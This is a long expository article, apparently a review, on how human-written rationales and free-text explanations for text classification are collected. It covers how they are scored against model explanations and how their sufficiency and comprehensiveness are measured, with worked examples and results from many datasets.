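# Human explanations as guidance for language models, and how to measure whether an explanation is informative enough

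## Human explanations of text labels and what they are used for

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. For example, a film review might be labelled positive or negative, a social media post hateful or harmless, and a factual claim supported or refuted. Researchers train classifiers on texts that people have already labelled. These training examples usually contain only the text and its label, not the person's reasons for choosing it. Since the 2000s, some researchers have also asked annotators, the people who label the texts, to give their reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the evidence for their labels, hoping that a model could then learn from fewer examples.

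In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) identified 65 datasets that contain human explanations. They found that researchers used the explanations as an extra training signal for classifiers, as training data for models that explain their own predictions, and as a standard for judging the explanations that models give.

An annotator might label the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving" as positive and mark the words "acting", "superb", "and" and "moving". The marked words are a rationale (some papers call them highlights, or evidence). A second annotator might instead write a free-text explanation, such as "The story is slow, but the praise for the performances outweighs that."

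The two kinds of explanation can convey different things. The written sentence states that the praise outweighs the complaint, which no selection of words from the review states. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) makes the more general point that a rationale conveys which parts of the input matter but cannot supply world knowledge that the input lacks. Researchers therefore tend to collect free text for tasks that need background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Wiegreffe and Marasović add a smaller class of structured explanations, which annotators write under constraints such as having to give a chain of separate facts.

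Explanations also take longer to collect than labels. Zaidan's annotators needed about twice as long per document when they had to highlight their reasons as well as label it, so explanations must be useful enough to justify the extra time.

### What a classifier does with a text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in the review is one token, the rationale is a string of ten digits, 0000010111, with a one for each marked token. Keeping only the marked tokens leaves "acting superb and moving", and removing them leaves "The plot drags but the is". Many of the measurements in this field compare a model's output on one of these fragments with its output on the whole sentence.

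Most classifiers now start as a general language model trained on a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of a single task. For each text, the resulting classifier gives every label a probability, and these class probabilities add up to 1. It might give a review 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative. It predicts the label with the highest probability. The probabilities are more sensitive than the prediction to changes in the text. For example, removing a word may lower the positive probability from 0.92 to 0.70 without changing the predicted label.

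At each layer, the model builds its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. Because every token gets a weight, a researcher can treat the tokens with the largest weights as the model's own rationale, or try during training to push the weights towards the words a person marked.

### How annotators produced the explanations

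Zaidan's team asked annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film, but did not ask them to find every relevant phrase. The reviews average 774 words, and the marks cover roughly a ninth of the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) later hired new annotators to mark all the evidence in 200 of the reviews as part of *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with rationales.

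*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a hate speech dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, annotators marked the words that justified the label, about five and a half per post. Mathew and colleagues turned these marks into targets for a model's attention. Normal posts had no marks, so they gave every word in them the same weight, which trained the model to spread its attention evenly. They could not always get the person who had chosen a label to mark the words, so some marks justify someone else's decision.

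Some HateXplain rationales may be sincere reasons for a questionable label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check of 597 test posts from the dataset on which a trained model disagreed with the official label. Two reviewers found problems with 335 of the labels, including "normal" labels on posts that contained derogatory language about a group. Because the check covered only these disagreements, it is a poor guide to the error rate in the whole dataset.

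In two other datasets, the rationales are whole sentences. MultiRC consists of reading-comprehension questions about short passages, with candidate answers that are true or false. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, its rationales are a by-product of checking that each question needed more than one supporting sentence. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia sentences and judged each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two verdicts, they also recorded the sentences they relied on. Those sentences alone had to give "strong reason to believe the claim is true", or stronger reason to believe it false. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators were also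 told not to use their own knowledge of the world.

The best-known collection of free-text explanations is e-SNLI, built on natural language inference. The annotator sees two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", one annotator explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed annotators the correct label and had them mark the essential words, then write an explanation using at least half of the marked words and some unmarked ones. The explanation had to make sense to someone who had not seen the two sentences.

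The rules changed with the label:

- For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise and justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain.
- For contradiction, they had to mark a word in both sentences, and one correct reason was enough.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, and again one reason was enough.

Camburu and colleagues then searched for explanations that only inserted the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ...", and had annotators redo them. These made up 11% of the total. They estimated the error rate after this step at 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for entailment, where annotators often gave only one of the required reasons.

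CoS-E and ECQA both contain human explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and they show how much instructions affect what people write. For CoS-E, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed one annotator per question the correct answer and asked why it was the most appropriate. The annotator had to mark at least one word of the question and write an explanation of at least four words. These light checks let some annotators put in little effort. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that one irrelevant remark about rivers and valleys appears as the explanation for 529 different questions in the later version of the dataset.

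*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) presents ECQA, a dataset whose annotators had to justify the right answer and refute each wrong one. One question is where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA version describes a disc made for skimming through the air, notes that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and rules out the roof and the tree because it gets there only after play. ECQA explanations average 49.5 words, against 6.8 for CoS-E. Three judges compared the two on 100 questions and on average preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases. A large margin is unsurprising, because the judges also scored completeness and the refutation of wrong answers, which ECQA's annotators were told to provide and CoS-E's were not.

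### All the evidence, or only enough

An annotator who has to justify the label "positive" for the example review could mark only "superb", while one who has to mark all the evidence must also mark "moving". If a model then picks out both words, a comparison with the shorter rationale counts "moving" as a mistake, even though it is evidence for the label.

Sometimes there is a practical reason for a rationale to include all the evidence for a label. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) studied personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and built the rationales of the WikiAttack dataset with moderators in mind. Someone who learns that a comment was removed because of one insult may conclude that the other insults in it were acceptable. Annotators therefore marked every attack they found, and the correct rationale for a comment without attacks was empty.

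Wiegreffe and Marasović object to treating an empty rationale as an explanation, because the absence of offensive content justifies the label "no attack" and annotators cannot highlight something absent. They object similarly to the highlights for neutral pairs in e-SNLI, which annotators made only as a step toward writing an explanation and which do not support the label by themselves. They advise asking, before collecting or using rationales, whether marked words can explain the label at all. This advice seems right, and it rules out using these rationales as a standard for models.

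A dataset's creators may not know how complete its rationales are until they check. Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of FEVER to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence, with no suggested time limit. Compared with the experts' collection, 95% of the ordinary annotators' sentences were correct, but they had found only 72% of the usable sentences. Many of the omissions were harmless. For example, an expert added 34 sentences for the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, most of them entries from a list of films. FEVER's follow-up competition, which *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes, addressed missing evidence by having annotators assess any new evidence that competing systems retrieved and adding to the test set accordingly.

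Researchers who reuse these datasets disagree about whether annotators marked all the relevant evidence. DeYoung and colleagues listed FEVER among the datasets in which they more or less had. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, classified it as incomplete, and the 72% figure supports their view. Both groups treated e-SNLI as complete. Wiegreffe and Marasović checked its guidelines and rightly disagreed, because annotators could satisfy the rules for two of the three labels with a single piece of evidence.

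### Resemblance, information and usefulness in training

Human explanations help answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model's explanation resembles the one a person gave, whether an explanation contains enough information to reach the label, and whether training on explanations improves a model. The film review shows how the answers can differ.

Suppose a classifier labels the review positive and its largest attention weights fall on exactly the four words the annotator marked. Its explanation then agrees perfectly with the annotator's, a property often called plausibility in the literature. But suppose the phrase "but the" occurred mostly in positive reviews in the training data, and the classifier relies on this spurious correlation. When the four marked words are removed, it still predicts positive with almost the same probability. The explanation misrepresents how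 the classifier reached its prediction, which is usually called a lack of faithfulness. A faithful explanation would have picked out "but the", which no human annotator would have marked, and shown the developer exactly what needed fixing.

*ERASER*, by DeYoung and colleagues, scores an explanation's agreement with human marks separately from its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the model used. In their baseline tests, attention weights tended to agree with human marks better than the other scoring methods did, but removing the words that attention ranked highest changed the predictions less than removing the words the other methods ranked highest. Agreement with human marks is therefore weak evidence about what a model used.

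An explanation can be informative even when it agrees poorly with an annotator's rationale. The single word "superb" covers only a quarter of the annotator's rationale, which lowers its agreement score, but it is probably all a reader or classifier needs to choose "positive". Conversely, Carton and colleagues found that an accurate model given only a human rationale often doesn't make the same prediction as it does from the full text.

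An informative rationale is also not always useful for training a classifier. If the classifier already treats "superb" as praise, marking the word teaches it nothing. If it has been relying on "but the", the marks might correct that, but they might also do harm. The annotator reasonably left "drags" unmarked because it doesn't support a positive label. A model trained to disregard unmarked words could learn to disregard "drags", and then misjudge a review in which the plot drags and nothing makes up for it. It would also be learning to attend to "and", which the annotator marked only because it sits between two words of praise.

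*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation should be judged by how much it helps a model predict, since two correct explanations of the same answer may share few words. Even CoS-E, which other researchers had criticised as noisy, did well by that standard. Models fine-tuned with its explanations, and given them again at test time, answered more questions correctly. However, the explanations may have helped by giving away the answer, because the CoS-E annotators had seen the correct answer before they wrote, and 58% of the explanations in the first version of the dataset contain it.

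## How closely a model's explanation matches a human one

Suppose a model's explanation of the film review marks "drags", "superb" and "moving". The annotator marked "acting", "superb", "and" and "moving", so the two rationales share two words. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, which is 2/3. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also marked, which is 2/4. The F1 score combines the two:

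F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

Intersection over union divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either rationale. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4.

Researchers often turn this last score into a pass or fail. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, count a text as a match if its intersection over union is at least 0.5, and report the share of texts that match. The example fails, but it would score 2/4 and pass if the annotator had not marked "and". *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) applies a similar threshold to spans, which are unbroken runs of marked words. The example also fails this test, because "superb" and "moving" each cover only a third of the annotator's span "superb and moving".

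F1 also includes credit for agreement that could occur by chance. A model that marked all ten words of the review would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would again be 0.57. Partly for this reason, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that random marking would produce. In the earlier example, the annotator and the model agree on seven of the ten words. If each had marked the same number of words at random, they would agree on 5.4 on average, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.35, compared with 0 for the model that marks every word.

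Many explanation methods give every word an importance score, so a researcher has to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the rationale before computing F1. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues keep about as many words as their annotators marked, roughly three in ten. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages F1 over 19 cut-offs.

Metrics that score a ranking need no cut-off. Suppose the model ranks the words of the review in the order superb, drags, moving, acting, but, plot, and, is, the, the. For the four words the annotator marked, precision is 1 at "superb", 2/3 at "moving", 3/4 at "acting" and 4/7 at "and". The average of these values, 0.75, is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a word the annotator marked ranks above one the annotator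 left unmarked. This is true of 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives 0.79.

Ranking words at random gives an average area under the ROC curve of 0.5, whatever the text. The AUPRC of a random ranking is roughly the share of words that the annotator marked, so it is 0.4 for the example sentence but only about 0.11 for film reviews with a ninth of their words marked. Comparing AUPRC values across datasets is therefore misleading.

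The choice of score can also change which model looks better. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained hate speech classifiers on HateXplain using several methods. One method scored 0.14 on thresholded intersection over union and 0.75 on AUPRC, while another scored 0.50 and 0.24.

### Comparing written explanations

The traditional scores for free-text explanations are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the model's text also occur in the human text, with a penalty if the model's text is too short. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

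A human explanation might read "The story is slow, but the praise for the performances outweighs that." If a model wrote "A dull plot matters less to this reviewer than excellent acting," it would give the same reason but get a ROUGE-1 score of zero, because the two sentences share no words. If it wrote "The story is slow, and the praise for the performances doesn't outweigh that," it would score 0.8, even though this explanation supports the opposite label.

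Two correct explanations can also differ in substance. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts human explanations from e-SNLI into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and knowledge of social norms. Each of its 1,002 sentence pairs had three explanations of the same label, and for 61% of the pairs, these used more than one kind of reasoning. For one pair, the annotators marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and another that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Explanations were less similar when they used more kinds of reasoning. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who chose different labels sometimes gave similar explanations.

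Low scores for language models are therefore hard to interpret. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had four models explain 840 examples from e-SNLI. Measured against the human explanations, the models' explanations scored 0.03 to 0.05 on BLEU and 0.28 to 0.37 on ROUGE-1. All four models scored 0.87 to 0.89 on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings and so tolerates rewording. Nearly every explanation looks bad on BLEU here, and BERTScore barely distinguishes the models.

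### Human rationales as a gold standard

The argument for judging models against human rationales is that researchers already treat the labels people choose as correct, so it makes intuitive sense, according to Carton and colleagues, to treat people's reasons as authoritative too. But a mismatch counts against a model only if annotators broadly agree with each other and mark everything relevant, and if a good model would rely on the same words they do.

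Annotators agree only moderately in several datasets. The table uses figures from Muscato and colleagues, Brandl and Eberle, and *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025). Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Dataset | What annotators marked | Agreement between annotators | Source |
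|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Words that make a post hateful or offensive | alpha 0.49 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain | Offensive words in Brazilian Instagram comments | alpha 0.62 | Muscato and colleagues |
| Climate-Fever (part) | Evidence for or against claims about the climate | kappa 0.36 | Brandl and Eberle |
| RaFoLa | Signs of forced labour in news articles | intersection over union 0.73 | Brandl and Eberle |
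| Czech and Slovak claims | The shortest passages that support a claim | F1 0.48 | Jarolím and colleagues |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked. Still, a model that perfectly reproduced one annotator's marks would often score poorly against another's. A common remedy is to keep only the words that most annotators marked. Muscato and colleagues object that this hides reasonable disagreement, since a model is then scored as wrong when it picks a word that only one annotator chose.

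Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether the differences are related to demographics. They recruited people from six groups, defined by age (under or over about 36) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white), and kept the answers of 744 of them. Each person labelled about ten texts and marked the words behind each choice. The texts came from two sentiment datasets and CoS-E. The researchers compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label, so that they could separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about labels. This left 152 to 209 texts per dataset.

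Even there, young Black annotators' rationales matched the other groups' least well, especially on sentiment, while white annotators' rationales were on average closer to everyone else's. Each text had one annotator per group, and in the smallest dataset a group was only 26 people, so the habits of individuals may explain some of these differences. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) argues that annotators have such habits, including different preferences among the labels. Some questions also allow several rationales. For example, annotators asked where people stand in a line outside can agree on "bus depot" and justify it with "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

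Annotators don't mark everything relevant in datasets such as FEVER, so a model can lose precision for finding real evidence they missed. Human rationales can also leave out something essential. Carton and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, for which the human rationale includes the release date but not the album's title.

Jarolím and colleagues adjusted their score for this problem because they had asked for the shortest convincing passage, not all the evidence. They pair each of the model's passages with at most one human passage, choose the pairing with the highest total F1, and average over the pairs. A model then loses nothing for finding additional evidence, but it can also mark irrelevant passages without penalty.

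Two studies give little reason to expect that a more accurate model will use the words a person would mark. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested 16 models, and the larger ones generally predicted labels more accurately. When the researchers derived rationales from attention weights, however, agreement with people fell as models grew, on all three datasets. With a second method, which traces the prediction back through the network to individual words, agreement fell significantly on only one dataset and rose on CoS-E. The decline may therefore have more to do with the explanation method than with the models. Carton and colleagues also found that accurate models often change their prediction when they see only the human rationale.

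Human rationales are better seen as examples of good reasons than as a gold standard of the kind labels can provide. A model's explanation that differs from the human one may give another good reason.

### What agreement scores are useful for

Measuring agreement is still useful, partly because models can be right for the wrong reasons. Accuracy can't reveal that a classifier relies on "but the" until it is tested on reviews in which the phrase introduces a complaint. Comparing the classifier's explanations with human marks can reveal this earlier, provided that the explanations are faithful.

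*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) applied this idea to document search. It used two collections of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted all the text relevant to a query, and asked language models to judge whether each article was relevant and to highlight the relevant passages. In the first collection, the small model Llama 3.1 8B correctly accepted 90% of the relevant articles. But when asked for the relevant passages, it highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases. It also accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles that search engines had ranked highest, so much of its high score on relevant articles came from a tendency to accept articles whether or not they were relevant. The highlights showed a similar lack of selectivity, although they are not strictly explanations of the judgements, because the researchers asked for the two in separate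 prompts.

Agreement also matters to the people who read explanations. A moderator who has to justify removing a post needs reasons that other people will recognise. In fact-checking and document search, users often want the evidence itself. In those cases, comparing the system's highlights with human ones directly measures how well it does its job.

Human explanations can also be used to check whose reasons a model's explanations resemble. On the sentiment datasets, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that models' rationales were generally closer to those of older annotators than to those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, though young white annotators were an exception on one dataset. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged only 0.05 in F1, but the average F1 was itself only 0.29. The groups whose labels a model matched best were not reliably those whose rationales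 it matched best, so a fairness check based on accuracy alone would miss differences in rationales.

### Training for agreement and faithfulness together

Since an explanation can match human marks and still misrepresent the model, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, tried to train for both goals at once. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the label, and an extractor, which scores each word's importance. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

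total = label errors + a × comprehensiveness penalty + b × sufficiency penalty + c × agreement penalty

The agreement penalty grows when the extractor's score for each word differs from the human mark. The comprehensiveness penalty grows when the classifier can still predict the correct label without the extractor's top-scoring words. The sufficiency penalty grows when the classifier can't predict the label from those words alone. Chan and colleagues calculate the last two penalties at several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

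Choosing the top words is an all-or-nothing step, so standard training can't pass corrections back through it. In the basic version of UNIREX, the agreement penalty therefore trains only the extractor, and the two faithfulness penalties train only the classifier. The extractor learns to imitate human explanations, while the classifier learns to depend on whichever words the extractor picks. UNIREX makes human-like explanations more faithful by changing the model they explain, so it can't show what an existing classifier relies on.

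The table gives AUPRC against human rationales, then comprehensiveness. The faithfulness-only version is trained without human rationales. It scores words by integrated gradients, a standard formula based on how sensitive the classifier's output is to each word.

| Dataset | Faithfulness only | Agreement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.84 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.32 |
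| Movies (full film reviews) | 0.09 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.28 |
| MultiRC | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.14 |

The Movies results show that agreement with human explanations can tell us little about a model. When trained only for agreement, the extractor reproduced the human marks almost perfectly, yet removing the words it chose lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.02. Measured against the human marks, integrated gradients ranked the words no better than a random order would, but removing its top words lowered confidence by 0.51.

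Training for both goals worked well on SST, with almost no loss of accuracy. On Movies, comprehensiveness reached only 0.28 and varied widely between training runs, and on MultiRC it hardly improved. Chan and colleagues average faithfulness, agreement and accuracy into a single score, and their best version beats the strongest earlier methods by 32.9% on it. This score can obscure a large loss on one measure. On MultiRC, training for both goals scores higher than training for faithfulness alone, although its comprehensiveness is only 0.14, compared with 0.51 for faithfulness alone.

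Chan and colleagues also ran a small test in which five annotators saw 50 SST sentences with highlighted words and guessed what the model had predicted. They guessed correctly 84% of the time with UNIREX trained for both goals, but only 41% of the time with A2R, an earlier method that the researchers had also trained on human rationales. Both methods had an AUPRC of 0.86. A2R often predicted the wrong label while highlighting the words a person would mark for the right one. Its explanations still scored well because the human rationales justified the correct label, whatever the model had predicted.

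### Large language models and human annotators

Brandl and Eberle asked four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters which words supported their answers, and compared the replies with human rationales wherever the model had chosen the right label. On English film-review sentences, agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it was between 0.21 and 0.48 for excessive overtime, which has obvious keywords, and between 0.12 and 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which often doesn't. On climate claims, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but the human annotators reached only 0.36 with each other, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the task.

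There is similar evidence for labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about among themselves.

In Saha and colleagues' study of document search, the larger model, GPT-4.1-mini, highlighted relevant text more accurately than Llama. Its F1 on the first collection was between 0.64 and 0.67, depending on the examples in the prompt. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered through an article. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision fell from 0.62 on articles with one relevant passage to 0.50 on articles with several.

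An F1 of 0.67 is hard to judge without knowing how well a second person would have matched the first. Jarolím and colleagues report that comparison for their 186 Czech and Slovak claims. Two people's highlights matched with an F1 of 0.48, while two mid-sized models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, reached 0.56 and 0.55 against one of the two sets of human highlights. These scores don't establish that the models find evidence better than people do, because they cover only cases in which the model copied its passages exactly from the text. One model failed to do so in 62% of cases, and the excluded cases may have been harder. Every model also matched the set of highlights used in this comparison better than the other set, which annotators had made with different software.

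All these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, but newer models may not agree with people more. In Jarolím and colleagues' tests, agreement rose from small to medium-sized models and then levelled off, even for a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Models often mark more than people do. In most of Saha and colleagues' tests, recall was higher than precision. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model that marked important words in film-review sentences. Its precision was 0.58 and its recall was 0.77, though the test used only 30 sentences. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, so studies should report precision and recall separately.

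A model can also mark texts consistently and still differ from people. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and human annotators highlight passages of poor writing, a more subjective task than marking the reasons for a label. The F1 between the model's highlights with and without examples in the prompt was 0.63, while its F1 against the human highlights was 0.14.

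## Whether the marked words are enough for the model's prediction

To test whether the marked words contain enough information to reach the label, researchers give a model only those words and compare its prediction with the one it makes from the full text. They can test a person's rationale this way as easily as a model's own. Agreement scores don't measure whether a rationale contains enough information.

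### From a training goal to a score

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together to produce rationales that are short but still lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. A generator picks words from a beer review, and an encoder predicts the beer's rating from those words alone. Training penalised wrong ratings, every word picked, and every switch between picked and unpicked words, which pushed the generator towards a few short phrases. Training used no human rationales, yet 96% of the words the generator picked to explain ratings of a beer's appearance came from sentences about appearance.

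Two networks that train together can also develop a code that gives away the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that predicts the label itself, then picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second network can then predict the label from the word's position. For the film review, the rationale would be "moving", but for a negative review it might be "The". These one-word rationales are fully sufficient for the prediction, but they don't explain why a review is positive or negative.

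Yu and colleagues therefore required the words left out of the rationale to be much less informative than the rationale. They set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** p(label | rationale) = p(label | full text)
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(label | remainder) ≥ H(label | rationale) + h
- **Compactness:** the rationale has at most s words, and at most c switches between picked and unpicked words

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the label still is, and h, s and c are constants the researcher chooses. The generator that picks first and last words fails the comprehensiveness condition, because the rest of each text still reveals the label. To enforce this condition, Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the remaining text, and trained the generator to make that network fail.

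In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues turned the first two conditions into scores for any classifier. Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text:

ERASER sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale)

ERASER comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(remainder)

Yu and colleagues define their conditions by how informative the words are about the label, while the ERASER scores depend on what one particular classifier does with the words. A perfectly informative rationale can therefore get a bad ERASER score if the classifier has learned the task badly.

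When an explanation method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report the result for words in random order for comparison. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.58 on average, while keeping random words lowered it by 0.49, so the attention-based rationales were worse than random ones by this measure.

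### Opposite signs and different labels

Suppose a classifier gives the example review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.80 when it sees only the rationale, "acting superb and moving", and 0.30 when it sees only the remainder, "The plot drags but the is". ERASER sufficiency is then 0.10, and a lower value is better. Carton and colleagues reverse the scale, so that higher values are better for both measures, and keep both scores between 0 and 1:

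sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale)) = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(remainder)) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

Two later papers use other versions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts in the opposite order. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) keeps ERASER's order but uses the probability of the correct label, and calls the result contextual impact. All four versions are known as sufficiency.

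| Source | Formula | Label scored | Better when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | full text − rationale | predicted | lower | 0.10 |
| Hsia and colleagues | rationale − full text | predicted | higher | −0.10 |
| Carton and colleagues | 1 − max(0, full text − rationale) | predicted | higher | 0.90 |
| Kamp and colleagues | full text − rationale | correct | lower | 0.10 |

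The choice of label makes no difference when the classifier is right, but it can reverse the result when the classifier is wrong. Suppose another classifier gives the review a 0.30 probability of being positive, and so predicts negative, but gives positive 0.90 when its input is the rationale alone. The probability of the predicted label, negative, falls from 0.70 to 0.10, so sufficiency on Carton and colleagues' scale is 0.40. The probability of the correct label rises, so a score based on that label would be 1, the maximum. The predicted label is better for judging whether a rationale explains what a classifier did, while the correct label makes more sense for judging whether a person's rationale supports the answer that person gave. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the correct label even though it evaluates explanations of a model's predictions, so readers can't infer from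 a study's purpose which label it uses.

Limiting the scores to values between 0 and 1 also hides some information. In one film-review sentence that Kamp and colleagues discuss, the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher positive probability alone than the whole sentence does. Carton and colleagues' version gives such a rationale a score of 1, the same score it gives a rationale that leaves the probability unchanged. But they found that removing the limits made little practical difference to their results.

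### What the model predicts from no words at all

A score of 0.90 sounds high, but its meaning depends on what the classifier does with an empty input. Carton and colleagues call the fall in probability from the full text to an empty input the null difference. If the classifier in the example gives an empty input a 0.50 probability of being positive, the null difference is 0.40, and even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.60. They rescale both measures accordingly:

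normalised sufficiency = (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5, which they cut to 1

The second value exceeds 1 before the cut because the remainder contains "drags", which lowers the positive probability below what the classifier gives an empty input.

Normalisation matters most when a classifier has a strong default answer. Suppose a detector of personal attacks gives a harmless comment a 0.90 probability of "no attack", and gives an empty input 0.88. An empty rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.98 before normalisation, although it contains no information, and 0 afterwards. Carton and colleagues found a real example in WikiAttack, where the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." has an empty rationale with a sufficiency of 0.971 before normalisation.

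Normalisation can make scores unstable when the null difference is small. If a one-word rationale gave the harmless comment a probability of 0.89, its normalised sufficiency would be 0.5, so a change of 0.01 in the probability would move the score by half the scale. If the classifier is at least as confident on an empty input as on the full text, the null difference is zero and the formula divides by zero. A study that reports normalised scores should also report the null differences.

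### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues applied these measures to the human rationales in six datasets: WikiAttack, SST, Movies, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. On each dataset they trained four types of classifier: logistic regression and random forests, which are relatively simple statistical methods; an LSTM, which is an older kind of neural network; and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. RoBERTa was the most accurate on every dataset.

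In five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency scores for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. But their comprehensiveness scores were 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler methods.

The simpler methods' low confidence explains much of this. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.60 probability of being positive and gives any fragment of it 0.50. Every rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.90 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10, whichever words it contains. Normalisation removed the tendency for weaker models to show higher sufficiency. Logistic regression still did very well on SST, where it often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so the null differences were small. The raw result is therefore poor evidence that better models have less use for human rationales, and it shows why raw scores shouldn't be compared across models.

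Normalisation also changed some comparisons between labels. In WikiAttack, the short or empty rationales for harmless comments had looked more sufficient than those for attacks, but after normalisation they were barely more informative than an empty input. In FEVER, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation closed this gap. In Movies and MultiRC, removing the rationale still mattered more for negative reviews and false answers, so the classifier's default answer can't explain those gaps.

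The scores also vary during a single model's training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep changing considerably. A small difference between two explanation methods might therefore disappear if the researchers stopped training earlier or later.

A low score can be the fault of the rationale or of the classifier, and individual cases show both:

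- The FEVER rationale that omits the title of the album *No Way Out* has a sufficiency of 0.005, and here the rationale is at fault.
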